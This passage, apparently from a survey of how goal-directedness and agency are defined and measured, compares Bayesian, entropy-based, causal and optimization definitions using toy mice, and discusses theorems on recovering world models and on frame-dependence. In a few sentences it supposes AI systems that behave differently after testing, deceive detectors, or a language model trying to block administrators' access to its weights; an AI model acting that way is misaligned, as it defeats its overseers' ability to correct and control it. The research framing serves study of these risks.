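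If the model changed its moves when told about new controls, whether that counted as adapting would depend on how we define its policy. The policy could be the complete rule from any prompt to any answer, which the weights determine. The description of the controls is then just another input, like the slope under the ball, and the rule doesn't change, so the model hasn't adapted. Or the policy could be the rule the model follows during this task, from its position in the grid to its next move. Describing the new controls changes that rule, so the model has adapted.

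The second reading fits better with how Kenton and colleagues treat people. They count humans as agents because humans usually adapt when told that their actions will have different consequences, and they specifically mention telling them in natural language. If we described a person as a fixed rule that maps everything they have ever heard to what they do next, no human would count as adapting either. It would be inconsistent to treat what a person hears as news about the world but what a model reads as merely an input, so frozen weights alone don't settle whether the model adapts.

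But this reading may be too broad. A thermostat with a switch for "heating" or "cooling" also adapts to what someone tells it, since it reverses its rule when someone sets the switch to match the machine. One difference is that the thermostat's designers anticipated this change, whereas a language model can respond to descriptions of changes that nobody planned for. If adaptation is a matter of degree, as MacDermott and colleagues hold, a language model would be far more adaptive than the thermostat.

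The formal test can also exclude the thermostat. An arrow is terminal, and so reveals a decision, only if the system stops responding to the change once its own actions have no effect. The thermostat fails because it still reverses its rule when someone disconnects the machine but keeps setting the switch to match it.

An experimenter could do the same with a language model by telling it that its moves no longer affect its position, and then changing the goal's location. If the model kept choosing moves toward each new location, it would fail too, and its earlier success would look more like a habit of heading for goals than a choice made for its consequences. A person might well fail this version of the test, since someone who must name a direction may point toward the goal even when the answer makes no difference. Arghal and colleagues didn't run such an experiment, so their results show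 that the model often responds appropriately to a changed grid, but not that it would meet the full causal definition.

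## Whether systems that behave alike can be told apart

We can test whether a definition of goal-directedness describes behavior or mechanism by applying it to two systems that behave identically but work differently. This test is more direct than telling a language model that its moves no longer matter and then moving the goal, which would only produce another observation of the model's behavior.

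Two mice in the three-square world can see the cheese. One, the planner, stores a map and the goal of reaching the cheese, simulates both moves, and makes the one that ends at the cheese. The other, the table mouse, looks up its move in a table with two rows: "cheese on the left, go left" and "cheese on the right, go right". Both get the cheese every time. Only the planner represents a goal and searches over plans, so a mechanistic measure should tell the two apart. A measure is behavioral if it has to give them the same score.

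### Scores that depend only on the policy

In the Bayesian test of Orseau and colleagues, the probability of "agent" is M_g / (M_g + M_d), and the observer calculates both mixtures from the inputs *x* and outputs *y*. If the cheese is on each side five times, the two mice leave identical records, and both score 36/47, or about 0.77. A high score means only that the agent hypotheses, which describe planners, predict the record well.

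The speed prior takes computing time into account, but it counts the steps of the programs on the observer's list of hypotheses, not the mouse's own computing steps. So a planner that deliberated for an hour over each move would still score 0.77. An observer who had looked inside both mice could replace the prior of one half, but the test has no rule for doing so.

MEG gives the same result. The actual system appears in its formula only as the policy π, which determines the average. The policies used as predictions depend on the utility function and the environment. Both mice have the same π, so they both score 0.69 for getting the cheese and have equal scores for every other utility function.

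We should expect formal versions of the intentional stance to give equal scores to systems that behave alike, since Dennett thought we could attribute a goal to a system without first finding it inside. Equal scores are a problem only for someone who takes a high score as evidence of planning.

### A larger table for the causal definition

The causal definition can separate a planner from a table. On the icy floor, a mouse whose table has the single row "go right" never adapts, while the planner adapts to changes in *p*, the chance of landing on the chosen side, and *q*, the chance that the cheese is on the right.

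A slightly larger table removes the difference. The formula for the chance of getting the cheese by choosing right can be rewritten as

1/2 + (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1)/2

so right is the better choice exactly when *p* and *q* are both above one half or both below it. Four rows cover these cases, and a fifth can give a default move for when the choice makes no difference. If this table mouse learns about the ice and the cheese as well as the planner does, it makes the same choice after every intervention. The discovery algorithm uses only the results of interventions, so it draws the same arrows for both mice and counts both as agents.

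The causal definition is therefore behavioral too, but it covers a wider range of situations. Kenton and colleagues say one can read it as either an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it.

### Disturbing the mouse's memory

*The ground of optimization* takes more of the system's internals into account, because a configuration includes the state of the mouse's memory. As long as nobody changes the memory, the planner and the table mouse both return to the cheese after a disturbance, and both belong to optimizing systems. Changing the memory can reveal a difference between them, especially in how easily someone can give each system a new target.

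Suppose the mice live in a 10 by 10 grid. The planner stores its goal in one place, so changing "the cheese" to "the top left corner" sends it to the corner from anywhere. The table mouse needs 10,000 rows, one for each combination of its own position and the cheese's. If its table always moves it sideways first and then up or down, someone would have to rewrite about half the rows to send it to the corner. Flint's tree is similar. According to *The ground of optimization*, changing the shape of its leaves would require altering the genetic code in all its cells at once.

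This method doesn't work in the three-square world because changing one of the two rows produces a mouse that always goes right, which is also an optimizing system. It can also fail in a large grid. A mouse could carry a separate table for each target and a number that selects which table to use. Changing that number would retarget the mouse, but the mouse still wouldn't plan anything. Easy retargeting therefore doesn't show that a system searches for ways to reach its goal.

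The table below summarizes the results and adds the search-based definition of Hubinger and colleagues for comparison. An asterisk marks the two definitions that formalize the intentional stance.

| Definition | Data it takes in | Planner and table mouse | Sense it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian test* | A record of inputs and outputs | Always the same score | Behavioral: how well goals predict the record, compared with rules |
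| MEG* | The policy and its environment | Always the same score | Behavioral: how well a goal predicts the policy, compared with chance |
| Causal definition | Policies under many interventions | Different only if they adapt differently | Behavioral, over a wider range of situations |
| Optimizing system | How the whole physical system changes, including its memory | Both qualify, but changing the memory can separate them | Behavioral, with some mechanistic evidence from retargeting |
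| Internal search | The algorithm that the system runs | Only the planner qualifies | Mechanistic |

### Measuring goals over hidden states

MacDermott and colleagues themselves think that mechanistic methods could improve on MEG in some ways. Someone who could reverse engineer a neural network's algorithm might learn which variables it aims at, including ones that someone observing its behavior wouldn't think to measure. That knowledge would still apply in new situations. But in 2024 they judged that such research was at an early stage and that behavioral methods were more tractable.

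They also plan to combine the two approaches by computing MEG for utility functions that take a network's hidden states (its internal activity) as input. The planner and the table mouse have different internal states, so they could then get different scores.

But hidden states usually include some trace of the network's next action, and MEG means little when the candidate goals can depend on the system's own actions. (For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes.) The observer would have to exclude the parts of the hidden states that merely encode the next action.

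### What behavior in one environment leaves open

The planner and the table mouse behave alike everywhere. A safety tester is more likely to worry about systems that behave alike during testing but differently afterward. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can infer about a system's choices in a new environment.

They assume that the system acts as if it were maximizing expected utility according to an internal causal model. They also assume that the system is "grounded", meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the original environment. The observer knows the utility and has seen the result of every available decision.

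In the main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, and the outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that improves blood pressure. Two internal models fit everything the observer has seen, but they lead to different treatment choices for the new patients. The table shows the average outcome each model predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

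| | Original patients, both models | With the second drug, model A | With the second drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The models make the same predictions for the 40 percent of patients in the original group who had improved blood pressure without the drug. They make different predictions about how the other 60 percent would respond to each treatment if a drug improved their blood pressure, which nobody has observed.

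Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. If the outcome *Y* is either 0 or 1, *z* is the value that the change imposes on everyone, and the AI has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out decision *d*\* only if some other decision *d* satisfies

P_d(Y = 1, z) > P_d\*(Y = 1, z) + 1 − P_d\*(z)

The left side is the worst case for *d*, in which it fails for everyone who would not have had the value *z* anyway, and the right side is the best case for *d*\*, in which it succeeds for all of them. The observer can't rule out treatment 0, because the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The AI's expected advantage from treatment 1 could be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8.

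Observing a system that is grounded in several environments narrows these ranges. But if the system learns only that some part of its world has changed, and not how, its earlier behavior doesn't rule out any decision. The bounds also become uninformative if the AI is pursuing a substitute for the measured outcome and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related.

Even when the environment stays the same, an observer can't infer all of an AI's beliefs from its behavior. For example, the observer can't tell whether the AI expects a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group, which is one definition of fairness. The data do limit how much harm the AI could believe it causes. In the treatment example, it could believe that between 0 and 40 percent of patients who get treatment 1 would have done better with treatment 0.

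These results concern behavior, even though they are stated in terms of internal models. Bellot and colleagues state in a footnote that their models represent decision-making in a way that tracks behavior, with no claim about the system's actual cognitive architecture. Watching the AI treat patients who take the second drug could distinguish model A from model B, but not a planner from a lookup table that gave the same answers.

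### Recovering a world model from a policy

Observing a system in many environments might reveal much more than observing it in one. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a system that adapts well to enough changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it.

For example, a mouse can't see the cheese but always lands on the side it chooses. It has learned the probability *q* that the cheese is on the right, which is 0.9, but the observer doesn't know *q*. The observer announces that, with probability *r*, someone will put the cheese on the left before the mouse moves. The cheese is then on the right with probability (1 − *r*) × 0.9, so an optimal mouse switches to the left when *r* passes 4/9. The observer sees the switch, solves (1 − 4/9) × *q* = 1/2, and recovers *q* = 0.9. If the mouse's expected utility can fall short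 of the best possible by up to 0.05, it may switch a little early or late, and the observer learns only that *q* is between about 0.86 and 0.95.

The general proof uses many such mixtures to recover both the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. Its main assumptions are:

- The system makes one decision, and the observer knows its utility function.
- The decision doesn't affect the utility by changing the environment. (This includes classifying images but excludes the icy floor, where the decision changes the mouse's position. Other researchers extended the result to such cases in 2025.)
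- The best policy depends on the environment.
- The system performs well under all "local" changes, which alter a variable without reference to the others, and under all random mixtures of those changes.

The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as one where a variable affects how much the outcome varies but not its average. The recovered model is exact if the system is optimal. Otherwise, its error grows in proportion to the shortfall in utility when that shortfall is small, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

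*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar theorem for a system that pursues many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, the system can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. The system sees the full state, acts deterministically and takes its goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The system's chance of achieving any such goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

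On the icy floor, an observer could let the mouse choose between two goals for its next ten attempts to go right. One is to land on the right at most *r* times, and the other is to land there more than *r* times. The mouse commits to a goal with its first move. If the probability *p* that it lands where it intends is 0.75, the better goal is "more than 7" when *r* is 7, with a 53 percent chance of success, and "at most 8" when *r* is 8, with a 76 percent chance. An optimal mouse therefore switches goals when *r* goes from 7 to 8, and the observer can infer from this that *p* is between about 0.74 and 0.84. More attempts narrow the range.

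For a transition with true probability P, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.75 and *n* = 101, the error is at most 0.065 if the system achieves 90 percent of the best possible success rate, and at most 0.19 if it achieves only 10 percent. Richens and colleagues also prove that no similar bound is possible for a system that pursues goals only for the next step. A mouse that has to land on the right in one move needs to know which move is better, but not whether that move works 51 or 99 percent of the time.

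In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, every trained system failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The recovered transition probabilities still had a low average error when the system did well on average.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to systems that choose randomly and can't see the full state. For random policies, the proof requires δ to be below one half. This limit makes sense because a mouse that flipped a coin between the two goals would achieve at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything about the ice.

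### Does encoding a model mean having one inside?

These theorems concern what a policy encodes. A table mouse could pass the icy-floor test with about ten rows, one for each value of *r*. None of the rows would contain the number 0.75, but an observer could still estimate it well by finding where the answers change from "more than" to "at most", just as with the planner.

Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy contains a world model, not that the system uses the model to plan. They add that a network's activations must also encode the model, because the activations determine the policy. This is correct if it means that someone could reconstruct the model from the activations on many different goals. But it doesn't follow that the network represents the transition probabilities anywhere while it chooses a single move. Probing studies look for that kind of representation, and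 finding one would be a stronger result.

The theorems also require the observer to know the goal already. Inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, whereas Richens and colleagues derive a world model from a policy and a goal. Their method can reveal what a competent system has learned about its world, but it can't test whether the system has goals of its own.

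A result about memory in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to establishing a fact about internals. It concerns a system that isn't told which environment it is in. Suppose someone may have reversed a mouse's controls, and the mouse can find out only by making a trial move on its way to the middle square. When it arrives and sees cheese on the right, it should choose right if the controls are normal and left if they are reversed. It sees the same thing in both cases, so its memory has to differ for it to choose correctly.

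Yamin and colleagues prove that if the discount is the same in both environments, the distributions of memory states must differ by at least 1 − 2ε/(ργ^t *g*), where 0 means they are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. Here ρ is the minimum chance that a nearly optimal system reaches the crucial state, *g* is the advantage of the right actions there over the wrong ones, γ^t is the discount for arriving at step *t*, and ε is the system's shortfall from the best possible value. With ρ = 1, *g* = 1, γ^t = 0.9 and ε = 0.09, the difference is at least 0.8.

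This does establish something about the inside of the system, whatever its design, provided its actions depend on the past only through its memory. But the table mouse needs the same memory, since it has to look up its move under "normal" or "reversed". Yamin and colleagues also show how to decode the environment's dynamics from memory, but their method assumes that the memory is enough to predict the value of each action for a range of additional goals. Good performance on the original goals doesn't guarantee that.

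The best behavioral evidence against a lookup table is the size the table would need. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their length. Ten attempts to go right have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes, and an experimenter could name any set of those outcomes as the goal, which makes 2¹⁰²⁴ goals, or about 10³⁰⁸. No physical table has a row for each. A mouse that could do well at any of them would have to calculate its moves somehow, though not necessarily by search. AlphaGo's policy network, for example, chooses moves without search.

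## How far the verdict depends on the observer's choices

Two observers can agree about everything a mouse does and still disagree about how goal-directed it is, because each of the four definitions requires them to choose something before measuring it. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that measuring agency always requires such choices. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively.

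### What the observer has to choose

The choice of which devices to consider is one of the most important in Orseau and colleagues' Bayesian test. Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese in all ten trials, with the cheese on each side five times. The table compares the probability of this behavior under the agent mixture, 1/11, with its probability under three classes of device.

| What the devices react to | Device mixture | Probability of "agent" |
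|---|---|---|
| The direction of the cheese, with one habit of approaching or avoiding it | 1/11 | 0.50 |
| The side the cheese is on, with a separate habit for each side | 1/36 | 0.77 |
| The side and the mouse's previous move, with a separate habit for each combination | 1/144 | 0.93 |

(The last row assumes that each of the four combinations came up two or three times.) More data won't make all these observers agree. In the first row, the agent and device formulas are identical, so the probability stays at 0.5, while in the other rows it approaches 1 if the mouse keeps succeeding.

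The prior probability of "agent" matters less in the long run. With the devices in the middle row, an observer who started at 1 percent instead of 50 percent would reach only 3 percent after the ten trials, but would reach 50 percent after nearly 400 perfect trials.

For MEG, the observer chooses the variables. The mouse that always goes right scores 0 for getting the cheese and 0.69 for reaching the right-hand square. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough. For example, a mouse might follow a pointless fixed route through ten junctions with two exits each. With a utility function that assigns 1 to that route and 0 to all others, the mouse scores 6.93, the same as a program that has learned the only way through a maze.

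An observer can give a system an empty goal, one that rewards whatever the system already does, by including its actions in the target, along with its observations if it reacts to what it sees. The observer can avoid such goals by leaving the actions out or by penalizing complicated utility functions, but either remedy is another choice the observer makes. The observer may also leave out the variable the system aims at, which makes the score misleadingly low.

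The causal definition requires the observer to decide which variables are mechanisms. In an appendix, MacDermott and colleagues use the mouse that sees the cheese to show that this choice can change the verdict. If the cheese's position, the mouse's move and the result are all ordinary variables, the algorithm finds no agent, because it looks for arrows between mechanisms and there are none. An observer could instead treat the cheese's position as a mechanism, since it determines which move leads to cheese, and the mouse's response as a decision rule. The arrow between them then connects two mechanisms, so the algorithm finds an agent, even though MacDermott and colleagues consider the two descriptions essentially the same causal model.

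Kenton and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a causal model presupposes a definite procedure for measuring and setting each variable. A mouse that can't see the cheese adapts if the experimenter moves the cheese for many visits but not for just one, so the labels describe a real difference. A mouse that can see the cheese follows it in both cases, which makes this example awkward for the causal definition.

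Flint's definition doesn't specify which features of a system to track or how small the target set must be. If we track only the temperature of a cup of coffee in a sealed room at 20 degrees, it ends up very close to 20 degrees whether it starts at 5 or 90, and it returns there after someone reheats the coffee a little. That looks like a weak optimizing system. If we track the position and speed of every molecule in the room, the system never settles into a small set of arrangements.

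Even when observers track the same features, they must decide how small the target set has to be for a system to count as goal-directed. Suppose a mouse wanders at random but never enters the left-hand square when the cheese is there. It converges on five of the six configurations of mouse and cheese. This mouse scores 0.26 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, compared with 1.6 bits for a mouse that always ends up with the cheese. Reporting the number of bits avoids setting a threshold, but the number still depends on how we count configurations.

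Observers must also decide what counts as rational. Jørgensen and colleagues show that a group can fail to count as a collective agent if rationality means making the best response to everything else in the model, yet count as one under a different notion.

### The case for frame-dependence

Abel and colleagues start from a definition of agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in 2009. In their version, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that to decide whether a system has each of these properties, an observer must make a commitment that the system doesn't settle. They call the four commitments together a reference frame.

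**Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. We might count the stick as part of the person or their surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, we could count a learning program's entire neural network as the agent, or only its last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Nan Jiang that important quantities, including which policy is optimal, can depend on where we draw the boundary.

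Abel and colleagues use the causal definition to make precise what it means for a system to be the source of its own action. A bird flapping its wings is the source of its movement, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball isn't. Under the causal definition, whether a system counts as an agent can depend on the choice of variables, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Jonathan Richens is an author of both papers.

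The verdict depends on which goals the observer allows. An observer can say that a broken thermostat stuck on one output wants the room at 20 degrees, or that a rock wants to convince everyone it is a rock. To exclude such goals, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or Dennett's test of usefulness.

Whether a policy adapts depends on what the observer counts as adaptation. A policy that assigns an action to every situation adapts whenever it responds differently to different situations, if any change in output counts, but it never adapts if only a change in the rule counts. The same ambiguity arises for a language model that reads about new controls in its prompt.

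The argument about boundaries is the least troubling for anyone who wants to measure agency. A person and a person with a stick are different systems, so it isn't surprising that their abilities differ. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their conclusion doesn't depend on boundaries alone. Adaptation is a better example of how the verdict depends on the observer, because the verdict can change while the system, its inputs and its outputs all stay the same.

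Even so, some verdicts hold in a wide range of frames. Abel and colleagues describe adaptivity as whether, and how much, a system's inputs influence its outputs. The broken thermostat always gives the same output, so it isn't adaptive on this description. An agent needs all four properties, so the broken thermostat isn't an agent either, whatever goals we attribute to it. We could reverse that verdict only by moving the boundary, for example to include a person who repairs the thermostat.

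### Does relative mean arbitrary?

The verdict depends on the observer's commitments, but it doesn't follow that those commitments are arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues call them. A passenger walking forward through a train might be moving at 5 kilometers per hour relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, but a measurement of 50 relative to the ground would be wrong. Similarly, the mouse that always goes right has a MEG of zero for getting the cheese, and an observer who calculates 0.69 for that target has made a mistake.

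The comparison with physics is limited because physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, but nobody has a general rule for converting verdicts about agency. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to future work.

Observers who disagree about whether the mouse is an agent can still compare their frames by making predictions, and here their predictions are similar. After the ten perfect trials in the table, the agent model gives a 92 percent chance that the mouse will go to the cheese next time. Device models with a habit for each side give 86 percent, and those that also react to the previous move give 75 or 80 percent.

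The predictions differ more in a new situation. Suppose the cheese was on the left in all ten trials and now appears on the right for the first time. The agent model still predicts a 92 percent chance that the mouse will go to the cheese, while devices with a separate habit for each side predict 50 percent. If the mouse goes to the cheese in the first five trials on the right, those trials favor the agent model over the devices by about 4 to 1.

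Devices with a single habit of approaching or avoiding the cheese make exactly the same predictions as the agent model in every trial. No observation of the mouse in this world could favor one description over the other, so choosing between them is a matter of wording or convenience.

Dennett held that there is an objective fact about how well the intentional stance predicts behavior. Abel and colleagues similarly suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. That would make the choice much less arbitrary, though some frames would do equally well and others would suit different purposes.

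Some levels can be worse than others for modeling a system as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues note that some thinkers regard even a single mind as a collection of smaller agents, which would mean that agency has no privileged level. But in their voting simulation, treating a country as one agent made the predictions worse when a randomly selected citizen decided for it.

### When two descriptions fit equally well

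McGregor and colleagues regard the intentional stance as optional, and they count it as a strength that their framework allows several valid descriptions of one system. They leave open whether a "true" agent would need to meet further conditions. In their framework, an observer attributes a goal and a set of beliefs together, and one of their results shows that the two are closely connected.

For example, suppose a rescue robot in thick fog has two chances to throw a rope to a swimmer. The swimmer is on the left with probability 0.6 and on the right otherwise, and the robot can't tell whether a throw succeeds. The best plan is to throw once to each side, and the robot throws left first. It learns nothing from that throw, so under ordinary Bayesian updating it should still believe that the swimmer is probably on the left, yet it throws right next.

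McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always describe an optimal system as updating its beliefs as though it had not yet succeeded. On this description, the robot throws right because it is now certain that the swimmer is there. They also prove that the observer can instead choose a description in which the beliefs update in the ordinary way. For instance, the robot may still think the swimmer is probably on the left but want to reach a swimmer it hasn't already reached. The two descriptions attribute different beliefs and goals to the robot but predict the same throws.

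*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the possibility that, for real systems, many similar attributions of belief predict the same behavior in every situation we care about, and that there is no "ground truth" about which is correct. We can often tell what a dog believes about unattended food because we know it wants the food. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its beliefs and its goals, so we can infer much less about either from its behavior.

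### This cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger

Rajcic and Søgaard think that measures of goal-directedness reveal only how a system relates to the framework someone uses to study it. One of their main arguments concerns granularity, or how finely we specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Even "wanting cheese" is ambiguous, since it could mean wanting to eat the cheese or only to own it legally. Adding a condition to a goal makes it narrower, and the same behavior may fit both versions. For example, a tennis player who wins quickly may have wanted to win, or to win within an hour.

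Experiments can distinguish many of these goals. Suppose that in half the trials a mouse finds cheese on one side and nothing on the other, and in the other half it finds cheddar on one side and mozzarella on the other. One mouse takes any cheese and chooses at random between the two kinds. Another also takes any cheese but always chooses mozzarella over cheddar.

| Mouse | MEG if the target is cheese or no cheese | MEG if the target includes the kind of cheese |
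|---|---|---|
| Takes any cheese | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Prefers mozzarella | 0.35 | 0.69 |

For the mouse that prefers mozzarella, the coarser target correctly measures how well a desire for cheese in general predicts its choices, and the finer target shows how much the preference for mozzarella adds to the prediction.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that this process has no natural end, since the next experiment could vary the brand of mozzarella. Any finite set of trials leaves some narrower goal untested. Usually this does no harm, as with the mouse's choice of brand. But in the AI case they compare to the mouse, a language model may be trying to block administrators' access to its weights, and a tester would badly want to know whether it would block one particular administrator or all of them. Because goals can always be specified more narrowly, it matters a great deal which situations the tester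 includes, but that doesn't make the answer for any given situation subjective.

The other main argument concerns systems that react to one another. Two mice smell cheese at one end of a grid, and each chooses a move that depends on the other's. The resulting graph contains a loop, so the usual formula, with one factor for each variable, no longer applies. Game theory offers ways around the problem, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and these methods require assumptions about whether the mice are cooperating. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing.

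This is a serious obstacle to predicting what two ideally rational mice would do, but less of one to measuring mice that already exist. If each move takes time, one mouse can respond only to what the other has already done, so the loop disappears when we model the moves in order. We can then treat the second mouse's actual policy as part of the first mouse's environment and calculate MEG as usual. Holding that policy fixed is another choice the observer should state, because the score applies only while the second mouse keeps to it.

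Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating these measures as useful tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions are suitable. Much of the dispute is therefore about what "objective" means. None of the four definitions qualifies if an objective measure must be free of choices by the observer, but MEG qualifies easily if the measure only has to give answers that are correct or incorrect once the observer has stated those choices.

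### Simulation and looking inside

As an alternative, Rajcic and Søgaard propose putting AI systems into realistic simulations with many agents and watching how their behavior develops under different constraints. Researchers could look for persistence, sensitivity to norms and attempts to change the course of events, without first deciding what goals the system has. Rajcic and Søgaard compare this to training pilots in flight simulators. They acknowledge that a simulation may not resemble the situations that matter, and that the ways people use AI keep changing.

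Simulation would help with some of the problems in this section, because it lets researchers vary the kind of cheese, the controls and the other mice. But they would still have to choose variables, because to say that a system persists, they have to say what it persists in doing. A mouse that keeps returning to a square after someone removes the cheese is persistent about the square but not about the cheese.

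Of the later researchers, Arghal and colleagues address the criticism most directly, citing Rajcic and Søgaard as one reason to look beyond behavior. Observers who judge a model's moves against its own decoded map no longer have to assume that the model represents the grid accurately. But they do have to choose a probe, and the map depends on that choice. Using only the linear probe would have produced a much less accurate map.

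Some AI agents store their goals in plain English. Two observers could agree that a stored goal guides what the agent does and still disagree about whether the agent wants anything, if they hold different theories of desire. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that such agents have beliefs and desires in the sense of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking takes place in an internal language, which in this case is English. But it acknowledges that theorists who model belief and desire closely on human psychology might disagree, because these systems are built so differently from people.
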